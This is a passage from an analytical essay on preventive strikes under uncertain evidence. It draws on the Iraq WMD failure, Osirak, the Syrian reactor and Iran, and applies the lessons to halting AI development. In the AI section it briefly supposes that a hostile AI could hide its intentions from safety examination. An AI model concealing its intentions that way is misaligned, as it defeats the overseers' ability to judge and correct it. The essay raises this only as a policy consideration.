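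The claim about biological weapons relied heavily on an Iraqi chemical engineer whom German intelligence had code-named Curveball. He described truck-mounted laboratories for making germ weapons. The Germans would not let American officers question him, but the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated nearly a hundred of his reports. In February 2003, Colin Powell, the secretary of state, showed the United Nations Security Council drawings of the laboratories. Another source seemed to confirm that they existed. The agency had already identified him as a fabricator, but his information remained in the estimate and in Powell's speech. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in 2004, and he told *The Guardian* in 2011 that he had made the story up.

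In its 2005 *Report to the President*, the Robb–Silberman commission, a presidential inquiry into the failure, examined the claims about chemical weapons. Analysts had taken tanker trucks at Iraqi munitions depots for the decontamination vehicles that accompany chemical weapons, although ordinary water or fire trucks could look the same. They also thought activity at the depots was increasing, but part of the apparent increase came from American satellites photographing the sites more often.

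### What inspectors found

United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before they withdrew in March 2003. Hans Blix, who led them, reported finding no stocks of banned weapons beyond a small number of empty chemical warheads. They did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began destroying them. Blix complained that Iraq had not accounted for large quantities of old chemical and biological agents, and he asked for months more to resolve the remaining questions. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, reported on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, that he had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. He said that the tubes were probably for rockets and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

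The Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team that searched the country after the invasion, reached similar conclusions with far greater access. Its head, Charles Duelfer, concluded in the 2004 *Comprehensive Report* that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. He found no evidence of biological weapons work after the mid-1990s. Two trailers that American officials had first presented as Curveball's laboratories had almost certainly produced hydrogen for weather balloons. Soldiers later found thousands of chemical munitions, but these dated from before 1991.

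Duelfer also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to restore his ability to make such weapons once international sanctions ended. A supporter of the invasion could therefore argue that it averted a later threat. But that threat was different from the one governments had described and more distant, and sanctions and inspections could have kept containing it for at least some time.

### How the error arose

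Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before. After the Gulf War, inspectors found a nuclear programme much more advanced than Western agencies had suspected, and until 1995 Iraq denied having made biological weapons. Analysts who had missed a real threat in 1991 were determined not to miss another, which made them more likely to report one that did not exist.

Iraq's secrecy also had a cause that they did not consider. In 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons without keeping proper records, so it could not later prove that they were gone. When its officials hid documents or gave evasive answers, they might have been protecting existing weapons or covering up earlier lies about weapons that no longer existed. They would have behaved in much the same way in either case, so their behaviour was weak evidence for either explanation.

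Analysts then discounted the failure to find anything, because they expected Iraq to hide its weapons well. Suppose someone thought in November 2002 that there was an 80% chance that Iraq had banned weapons. Suppose also that inspectors would have had an even chance of finding nothing if the weapons existed, and would certainly have found nothing if they didn't. By Bayes's rule, the fruitless searches should have lowered the probability to

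(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 67%.

The analyst could have remained at 80% only by believing that inspectors had no chance of finding real weapons. John Chilcot's British inquiry found in *The Report of the Iraq Inquiry* (2016) that neither intelligence officials nor policymakers in London had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons.

Saddam's fear of Iran may have made his position harder to interpret. Duelfer concluded that Saddam regarded Iran as his main enemy and wanted to keep it uncertain about what he had. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried that letting inspectors back would reveal Iraq's weakness to Iran. He did not tell his generals plainly that the weapons were gone until late 2002. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) doubts that he was bluffing. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, she uses Iraqi records to argue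 that the regime feared that admitting past deception would bring more punishment, and that its leaders struggled to make their own subordinates cooperate with inspectors. Both accounts give reasons why a regime without weapons would behave suspiciously.

The inquiries agree that analysts expressed more confidence than their sources justified. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that most of the estimate's key judgements were either overstated or unsupported by the evidence. It criticised analysts for "layering", or building new conclusions on earlier ones without carrying forward the uncertainty. If four inferences in a chain are each 80% likely, given the ones before, the chance that all four are correct is only 41%. In Britain, Robin Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*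 (2004) found that the government's public dossier had left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was, so readers would have thought it firmer than it was.

### Whether better intelligence would have prevented the war

The political scientist Robert Jervis (2006), in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures*, argues that it was reasonable to conclude that Iraq had active weapons programmes, but not to be so certain of it. Saddam had built and used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and given up large oil revenues by failing to satisfy them. Active programmes seemed the most plausible explanation, and almost nobody, even among governments that opposed the war, offered a convincing alternative before it began. But analysts believed doubtful reports because they fitted this picture, then treated those reports as further evidence for it. Jervis thinks that better methods would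 have led them to say that Iraq probably had weapons programmes but that the direct evidence was thin. He doubts that they would have concluded that Iraq had disarmed.

Paul Pillar was the senior American intelligence analyst for the Middle East at the time. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), he argues that the Bush administration had already decided on war and used intelligence to justify it. The White House never asked for the October 2002 estimate, which was produced only because senators wanted it. British records of a July 2002 meeting in London also support his argument. The head of Britain's foreign intelligence service told the meeting that in Washington "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". The Senate committee and the Robb–Silberman commission found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their conclusions, but neither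 inquiry examined how the administration had used the intelligence.

Jervis better explains why analysts were wrong, because their belief in Iraqi weapons predated the Bush administration and other countries' agencies shared it. Pillar better explains the decision to invade. If the evidence had been driving that decision, the inspectors' reports in early 2003 should have caused some hesitation, but the two governments went ahead without reassessing the evidence. Jervis himself doubts that a more cautious estimate would have stopped them. Better evidence therefore improves preventive action only when the people in charge are still willing to change their minds.

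### What the war cost

Estimates of the deaths differ because researchers count different things. Iraq Body Count, which compiles deaths from press and official records, lists roughly 187,000 to 210,000 civilians killed by violence in the twenty years after the invasion. Household surveys can capture deaths that nobody recorded, but they depend on a small sample and people's memories. The Iraq Family Health Survey estimated 151,000 violent deaths by June 2006, whereas *Mortality after the 2003 Invasion of Iraq* (Gilbert Burnham and colleagues, 2006) estimated about 601,000 for nearly the same period. The American Association for Public Opinion Research later censured Burnham for refusing to disclose parts of his method, so the higher number deserves less weight. *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (Amy Hagopian and colleagues, 2013) estimated 405,000 additional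 deaths from all causes by the middle of 2011, with a range from 48,000 to 751,000. Nearly 4,500 American and 179 British service members also died.

Before the invasion, the White House budget director suggested the war would cost $50 billion to $60 billion. Neta Crawford (2023), in *Blood and Treasure*, put American spending on the wars in Iraq and Syria at about $1.8 trillion over twenty years, or $2.9 trillion with the future care of veterans. These totals include the later campaign against the Islamic State. That group grew out of an al-Qaeda branch that formed during the occupation, and it seized the city of Mosul in 2014. The war in Syria and the policies of Iraq's government also helped the group grow, so not all of that cost resulted from the invasion. The invasion also removed Iran's main rival in the region. The US Army's history of the war, published in 2019, concluded that "an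 emboldened and expansionist Iran appears to be the only victor".

Acting on mistaken evidence can create some of the dangers the action was meant to prevent. Planners in 2003 gave that possibility far less attention than they gave Iraq's suspected weapons.

### Whether a false alarm weakens later warnings

A mistaken strike may also do harm if it leads people to ignore the next warning. People who learn that an agency is more prone to error than it seemed have good reason to give less weight to its next claim, at least when that claim rests on similar evidence. The danger is that they will also dismiss much stronger evidence, or accept a warning and still refuse to act on it.

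Al-Shifa offers limited support for this concern. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the weak evidence about the plant, the failure to kill bin Laden, and claims that Clinton was trying to distract the public from a scandal probably all contributed to later caution about using force against bin Laden. Berger denied feeling constrained. Officials also had more practical reasons for caution. Cohen and the country's top general considered the training camps too primitive to be worth expensive missiles, and Clinton and Berger worried that another miss would bring bin Laden new recruits. The doubts about al-Shifa also did little to stop governments and newspapers from accepting the claims about Iraq less than five years later.

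The effect of Iraq is easier to see. In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against a motion that could have led to British military action in Syria. David Cameron, the prime minister, said in the debate that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. Many opponents accepted that the Syrian government had used poison gas, but they doubted that an attack would help and feared being drawn into another long war. The memory of Iraq may have made people less willing to act even when they believed the warning. In 2007, President Bush had declined to bomb a suspected reactor in Syria after his agencies told him they had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme.

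Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American officials publicly warned that it was preparing to attack. A reporter at the State Department cited Iraq's missing weapons when he asked for proof, and several European governments also doubted the warning. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, gave a different reason for his country's mistake. He said French analysts had thought Russia had too much to lose from an invasion to attempt one. Britain, which had also been wrong about Iraq, believed the warning. The earlier false alarm probably added to the doubts, but it does not explain why only some governments believed the warning.

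Research on natural disasters has larger samples, though storm warnings are more routine than cases for war. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. By contrast, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, found that residents of the Carolinas who had experienced an unnecessary hurricane evacuation were not much less likely to leave the next time. People can forgive a false alarm when they understand why forecasters issued it, but repeated false alarms seem to do harm.

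Secrecy makes that understanding harder to achieve. In January 2025 the United States accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons and imposed sanctions on its commander without publishing evidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*. It did so despite its earlier mistake at al-Shifa. Sudan denied the accusation and complained that the United States had bypassed the international body responsible for investigating it. More evidence became public in September 2026, when newspapers described documents, videos and messages that appear to show the army making chlorine weapons, according to Semafor's *New dossier sheds light on Sudan chemical weapons allegations* (2026).

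## Whether strikes remove the threat: Osirak and later attacks on nuclear programmes

Even when a threat is real, a strike may fail to remove it. Saddam Hussein probably wanted nuclear weapons when Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981. Iraq never built any, but experts still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought one closer.

### The reactor and its safeguards

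Iraq began negotiating with France for a reactor around the end of 1974. It wanted a model that could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). France instead agreed to sell a 70-megawatt research reactor that was much less efficient at making plutonium. Saddam, then vice-president, said publicly that the purchase was the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

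A reactor produces plutonium when some of its uranium absorbs neutrons. Even the most advanced bomb design needed about 5 kg of plutonium, and estimates of Osirak's output differed by a factor of eight.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to produce 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

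These figures apply only if nobody would have stopped the work. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were to visit every two to four weeks. French technicians worked at the site every day. To make plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times and use far more fuel than normal research required. France supplied the fuel and had promised to shut the reactor down if it detected weapons work, according to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*.

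Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued after the raid that Iraq could have defeated these checks by working between inspections or inventing reasons to keep inspectors out. Iraq had already shut them out for some months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

Reiter's argument is more convincing about secret diversion than about open defiance. France had already delivered about 12 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93%. That was less than half the amount the IAEA considers enough for one bomb, and France planned to replace it with a fuel unsuitable for weapons. But after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq secretly prepared to build a bomb with fuel that was under IAEA safeguards, so it was willing to break the rules once it was desperate enough.

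### Israel's decision and the raid

Israel first tried to stop the reactor by other means. It appealed to France and the United States without success. In April 1979 its agents damaged reactor parts in France that were awaiting shipment to Iraq, and Israel may also have killed three engineers who worked on the programme. Iranian aircraft bombed the site in September 1980 but did little damage.

Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Saddam would use nuclear weapons to destroy Israel. His policy of preventing hostile states from acquiring them became known as the Begin Doctrine. Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started running, arguing that bombing it later could spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. The physicist Richard Wilson, who inspected the ruins in 1982, disputed the fallout risk. If he was right, Israel had more time to decide than it thought.

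Amos Yadlin, who flew on the Osirak raid and later headed Israeli military intelligence, describes a wider dilemma in *The Begin Doctrine*, a 2018 article from the Israeli research institute INSS. An early attack is feasible but hard to justify, while one that the world would accept may come too late. He also gives the case against attacking: Israel might lose pilots, face sanctions or start a war, and an attack would delay a determined enemy by only a few years, or might make it try harder. Such objections divided Israel's leaders. Yitzhak Hofi, the head of the Mossad, and Yehoshua Sagi, the head of military intelligence, pressed Begin to call off the raid when the immediate danger seemed to have receded.

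On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. In *Resolution 487* (1981), the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. It noted that the IAEA had found the safeguards in Iraq satisfactory, and it considered Iraq entitled to redress. But the Council imposed no sanctions, and Yadlin regards the international response as fairly moderate.

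### What Iraq did next

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced the country onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

Reiter puts the start of Iraq's weapons effort earlier, writing that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. His source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose reliability others have questioned. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that Iraq was exploring nuclear technology before 1981 but calls the effort "directionless and disorganized". They therefore disagree partly about when an ambition becomes a programme.

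Saddam became more committed to getting a nuclear weapon after the raid. In September 1981 he brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel. Reiter reports that the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. He gives no dates for the figures, and the war with Iran and the invasion of Kuwait gave Iraq other reasons to expand the programme, so the raid may explain only part of the growth.

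The new programme used enriched uranium instead of plutonium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the type needed for a bomb, and Iraq planned to raise that share with centrifuges and other machines. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more. Jafar expected to have enough material for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

Other governments detected little of this work. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), two years after the raid, the CIA reported that it still could not identify a weapons programme in Iraq. Its analysts thought Iraq would need a large reactor from abroad to produce its own bomb material. Iraq had stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while Iraqi scientists worked at sites the inspectors never visited.

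In August 1981, the State Department's intelligence branch judged that Israel's raid on Osirak had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in a nuclear weapon, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

### What would have happened without the raid

Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years. The analyst Jeremy Tamsett argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to rely on enrichment, which it could not master in time. Kenneth Pollack, a former American official, thinks the raid delayed the programme just long enough for the Gulf War and the inspections that followed to end it.

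Reiter replies that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the strike. French staff would probably have noticed an attempt to make plutonium, and France would have cut off the fuel. Even with enough plutonium, Iraq had not worked out how to detonate a bomb or make one small enough to deliver. Tamsett also assumed that Osirak could produce 25 kg of plutonium a year, about three times Israel's own estimate.

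The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what Iraq would have done if the reactor had survived. Suppose that, after the raid, Iraq had a 20% chance of building a bomb by 2000. The raid halved the danger if the chance without it would have been 40%, but doubled the danger if that chance would have been 10%. Iraq's failure to build a bomb is compatible with either.

Reiter makes a good case that Osirak was a poor route to a bomb, but it is less clear that Iraq would have avoided a secret programme if Israel had left the reactor alone. Saddam had wanted a weapon since at least 1975, and frustration with inspections might eventually have led him to work in secret. Reiter replies that the raid probably made him do so sooner.

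Yadlin, who defends the Osirak raid, concedes that later events lengthened the delay. Fields thinks Saddam might have had a bomb by the middle or late 1990s if he had not invaded Kuwait. Israel could not have planned on that invasion, so the length of the delay is little reason to expect similar results from another strike.

### Three measures of effectiveness

The Osirak dispute involves three separate effects. A strike may gain time, change the target's resolve and reduce what outsiders can see.

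**Time gained** is how much later the threat matures than it would have without the strike. Its value depends on what happens during the delay. Suppose each year brings a 10% chance that a war, a new government or an agreement ends a weapons programme. A two-year delay then gives a 19% chance that the programme ends before it succeeds, and a ten-year delay gives a 65% chance.

A **change in resolve** can reduce or reverse that gain. Suppose a state is four years from a bomb, and a strike leaves it ten years away at its old pace. If it keeps to that pace, the strike gains six years. If it works twice as fast, it needs five years, so the strike gains one. If it works three times as fast, it finishes eight months sooner than it would have without the strike. And if a strike creates a programme where none existed, the resulting danger counts as a harm of striking when calculating the strike threshold.

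**Loss of visibility** makes the other two effects hard to measure and later decisions more likely to be wrong. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, just after the inspectors had left. The attacks hit only one site relevant to nuclear weapons, and Iraq then kept inspectors out for the four years before the mistaken claims of 2002.

These measures also apply to curbing an AI. If a developer halts training, the time it gains has little value unless someone uses it to make the system safer or other developers halt too. Destroying a rival state's data centres might turn a commercial project into a secret military one with a larger budget. Developers who pause their own system can still examine it, so loss of visibility is mainly a danger when a government acts against a project it does not control.

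### The Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007, Israel destroyed an unfinished reactor at al-Kibar, near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. North Korea had helped build it, and Syria had hidden it from the IAEA.

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. American agencies were highly confident that the building contained a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they could not find the facilities Syria would need to turn the reactor's plutonium into a bomb. Syria might have hidden those facilities or not yet built them, so the failure to find them did not settle the question. Bush refused. His memoir, quoted in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, gives as another reason that bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback".

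The two governments disagreed more about how much evidence they needed than about the reactor itself. Israel had fought Syria several times and would have been the most likely target of a Syrian bomb. The United States was in less danger and had already gone to war over weapons that Iraq did not have.

The strike appears to have worked much better than the raid on Osirak. Syria did not retaliate, and no evidence has emerged that it tried to rebuild the reactor. Israel did not admit responsibility for more than ten years, and Yadlin believes this silence allowed President Bashar al-Assad to avoid responding publicly. Syria also depended heavily on North Korean help, so it would have struggled to replace the reactor. The strike did make the site harder to inspect, because Syria bulldozed the ruins before inspectors could see them. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely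 been a reactor.

Assad's long-term resolve is unknown, because civil war broke out in Syria in 2011. The Islamic State later seized the area around the site, and Yadlin argues that the group might have obtained nuclear material if the reactor had still been there. Israel could hardly have foreseen this in 2007. As in Iraq, an unrelated war made the strike look more decisive than it might otherwise have looked.

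### The wider record

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps have studied attacks on nuclear facilities more systematically. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) summarises two studies, one on what leads states to attack and one on whether the attacks worked.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines why states attack nuclear programmes. It lists the cases since 1941 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and uses a statistical model to compare conditions such as past wars and types of government. States were more likely to target authoritarian countries and countries they had already fought. The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. An effect that large compared with its standard error would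 rarely arise by chance. Other researchers reproduced the figure from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not show that the model was the right one.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred states. The case histories in Fuhrmann's later chapter seem to conflict with this. India feared condemnation when it decided against bombing a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s, and the United States held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences. One possible explanation is that Fuhrmann and Kreps's data include attacks that leaders considered but never carried out. Fear of the consequences may stop leaders from ordering a strike even if it does little to stop them from considering one.

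A study of 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007 found that those in peacetime delayed the target's programme, though only modestly. Attacks during wars did less, because they often missed or because the attackers did not know where important facilities were. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's nuclear programme, but set production back by only a few months. In 1991, some of Iraq's nuclear sites survived because the United States did not know about them.

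There is little evidence about peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two, on Osirak and al-Kibar, and both programmes had concentrated their most important work at one site. Israel chose targets it expected to be able to destroy, while governments that faced harder ones often decided not to attack. These two cases are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a state attacked a large, dispersed programme.

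The attacks that gained time also came well before the target could build a bomb. At that stage the attacker has less to destroy, but also less evidence that the threat is real. Waiting for better evidence may therefore make a strike less effective.

### Iran since June 2025

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted that bombing Iran would probably not work, because its facilities were spread across the country, some might be secret, and its own scientists could rebuild what an attacker destroyed. They also thought an attack was less likely than the media suggested, because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. By the end of 2024, Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly, so this second argument largely no longer applied.

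Iran had more than 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That would have been enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further, to the level of about 90% that a bomb typically needs. But Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme*, noted that American intelligence did not believe Iran had decided to build one. She thought its leaders were keeping the option open to gain diplomatic leverage. The uranium was strong evidence of Iran's capability but much weaker evidence of its intentions, since a government seeking leverage would want the same stock as one preparing to build a bomb.

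Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The campaign lasted 12 days. President Donald Trump announced that it had "obliterated" Iran's programme. A leaked preliminary report from the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a setback of only a few months, but the CIA's director said that rebuilding key sites would take years. The Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

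These estimates partly measure different things. Rebuilding a large enrichment plant may take years, but a state that still has uranium enriched to 60% might need only a small plant to make enough for a bomb. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, except one at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had told the IAEA about that plant on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit the next day. Its exact location and condition remain unknown, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026).

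The loss of information about Iran's programme is therefore easier to establish than the time the strikes gained. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the strikes, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Since then, Iran has kept them away from the bombed sites, though they visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026. They have been unable to locate either the highly enriched uranium or more than 8,500 kg of less enriched material.

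Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign. The heaviest fighting subsided in April. Trump says the war was meant to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. If so, he did not believe the earlier strikes had removed the danger for long, despite what he had claimed at the time.

The effect on Iran's resolve is uncertain. Iran denies seeking a bomb and argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It also accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' work as legal cover for strikes. A government might exclude inspectors because it is secretly building a bomb, or because it fears their reports would help attackers choose targets. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center also points out that bombing a state's research reactor may have a different effect from attacking a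 state that already knows how to make its own nuclear fuel. Osirak is therefore an imperfect guide to what Iran will do.

The IAEA's governing board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026. On 13 November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The State Department is offering a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. Inspectors could once have gathered some of this information on a routine visit.

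## Waiting for better evidence, and the rule of imminence

Israel could have waited to learn what Iraq and Syria would do with their reactors, but a later strike might have achieved less. Law and ethics have mostly dealt with this choice through a general rule that permits a first strike only when an attack is imminent.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a threat has a 20% chance of being real and, if real, would cause a loss of 100. A strike now is certain to work and would cause a loss of 10. Never acting has an expected loss of 20, so the strike looks justified.

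The actor could also wait until the truth comes out and strike only if the threat is real. Let *e*₂ be the effectiveness of that later strike. The expected cost of waiting is

0.2 × (10 + 100 × (1 − *e*₂)).

If a later strike would work as well as an early one, the loss from waiting is only 2. If it would avert only half the harm, the loss is 12, which is worse than acting now. Waiting is the better choice as long as *e*₂, the share of the harm a later strike would avert, stays above 0.6. Any harm the threat does before the later strike lowers *e*₂.

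Waiting has an 80% chance of saving the actor from a mistaken strike, which is worth 8 on average. In return, the actor gives up 20 × (1 − *e*₂), because a real threat may have become harder to stop. Waiting becomes less worthwhile as the threat becomes more probable. At a probability of 50%, it is better only if *e*₂ stays above 0.9.

The loss from acting may also grow. If it doubles during the wait because people have come to depend on the target, *e*₂ must stay above 0.7 instead of 0.6. This is a particular concern with an AI, because it can become more useful every month to the people who might have to withdraw it.

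The example assumes that waiting will reveal whether the target is dangerous. If the actor would detect a real threat only 80% of the time, *e*₂ must stay above 0.725, even if there are no false alarms. If dangerous and harmless targets would continue to look the same, the actor learns nothing by waiting.

Iraq in March 2003 was a good case for waiting. Hans Blix's inspectors were already in the country and American troops were nearby, so Iraq was very unlikely to become much harder to defeat in the extra months Blix had asked for.

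### Germany in 1936 and China in 1964

On 7 March 1936, Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, a border region it had agreed by treaty to keep free of soldiers. Britain and France protested but did not fight. Three and a half years later they went to war with a much stronger Germany, and the Rhineland has become a standard example of a missed chance.

Levy reports a less familiar explanation of their restraint, from the political scientist Scott Silverstone. British leaders feared that military action would not solve their country's security problems. They and the French also worried that even a successful preventive war would look illegitimate to their own people and leave an unstable peace. Levy thinks this argument is important but wants more evidence for it, from 1936 and from other cases.

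If Silverstone is right, the two governments doubted that an early strike would work, whereas the example above assumes it would. Suppose a strike now would avert only half the harm. The total expected loss from acting now is then 20, with 10 from the strike and 10 from the remaining harm, and waiting is better as long as *e*₂ stays above 0.1. So if an early strike would be weak, waiting can be the better choice even when a later strike would be less effective.

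The evidence in 1936 was also ambiguous. A German government that wanted only to end the restrictions imposed after the First World War would have moved its troops into the Rhineland too. Hitler's occupation of Prague in March 1939 was far better evidence of his aims, since he could no longer claim to be uniting Germans. By then he also had a far larger army. Britain, which believed Germany's lead was temporary, had used the interval to build fighter aircraft and radar. Waiting turned out terribly, since the war that followed killed tens of millions of people. But nobody knows whether a war in 1936 would have removed Hitler or left a resentful Germany to rearm again.

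*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, 2000) describes how American officials faced a similar choice when China was developing its first nuclear weapon. In July 1963, President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about limiting or preventing China's nuclear development. Khrushchev was not interested. The following spring, a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, studied the case for attacking China's nuclear sites. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political costs and military risks. He thought an attack would probably delay China's program by only a few years, and the United States could not be sure it had located all the important sites.

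In September 1964, the president's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. They left open the option of striking its nuclear sites if war broke out for another reason. China tested its bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so an attack based on their understanding of the programme might have missed the most important parts of it.

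China has never used a nuclear weapon, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test. Waiting did have a downside, because China later helped Pakistan develop its own bomb. But the United States could still deter China once it had nuclear weapons, which made a missed threat much less dangerous. If people would have no means of restraining a hostile AI after it had become powerful, the American experience with China is a poor argument for waiting.

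### Whether a halt to AI could be undone

Waiting is attractive when a strike can't be undone but a decision to hold back can be reversed. If officials had spared al-Shifa, they could have reconsidered a week later, but they could not undo its destruction. With AI, people disagree about whether the permanent error would be curbing a system unnecessarily or failing to curb a dangerous one.

The researcher Katja Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that wrongly stopping AI is a small mistake compared with failing to stop dangerous AI. She expects badly designed rules mostly to slow AI down by accident, which she considers the same small mistake. She also thinks there is little risk of an extremely long halt, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that would do them so much good. She compares refusing to stop for fear of never restarting to being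 on fire and objecting to the water because one might never get warm again. She adds that people who refuse for this reason are assuming that people today are much more capable of making choices than people later will be.

The LessWrong user wolajacy replied that a pause could end progress for good without anyone intending it. If the law allowed development to resume only after developers had proved their systems safe, they might never meet that standard, because a hostile AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. A temporary ban would then continue by default. Restarting could also become more dangerous the longer the ban lasted. If chip production continued during the ban, developers would have far more computing power when it ended, and AI capabilities might jump almost overnight.

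Even a small chance of a permanent halt can matter. Suppose a halt causes ordinary losses of 10, and losing advanced AI forever would be a loss of 1,000. A 1% chance that the halt is permanent then adds an expected loss of 10, which doubles the strike threshold.

Some past moratoriums ended within a few years, while others have lasted. Biologists suspended some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety guidelines within about two years. The US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017. Italy, however, closed its nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl disaster and has not reopened them. AI has more companies and governments eager to resume than nuclear power had in Italy, so Grace is probably right that a halt would eventually end. Her case is weakest for a halt that all major powers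 enforce. This would be the most effective kind, but the institutions enforcing it could also keep it going after the danger had passed.

One way to reduce this risk is to agree in advance on how a halt would end. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, the supporter of a pause proposes that the United States and China build the means to monitor a pause and choose a "red line" that would trigger it. They would also set "green lines", the methods of control they would need to see before development resumed. Such conditions would help only if developers could meet them and governments could tell when they had.

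A halt to training would also be a smaller loss than many people imagine. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that developers could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today. Because society would forgo only improvements, *C* is lower than it would be for withdrawing existing models, at least until people need the next generation of models to repair or defend the systems the current one runs.

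### What delay costs people now alive

A halt may be reversible for humanity, but not for the people who die before it ends. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He makes the comparison because everyone now alive will die of age or illness unless medicine improves enormously.

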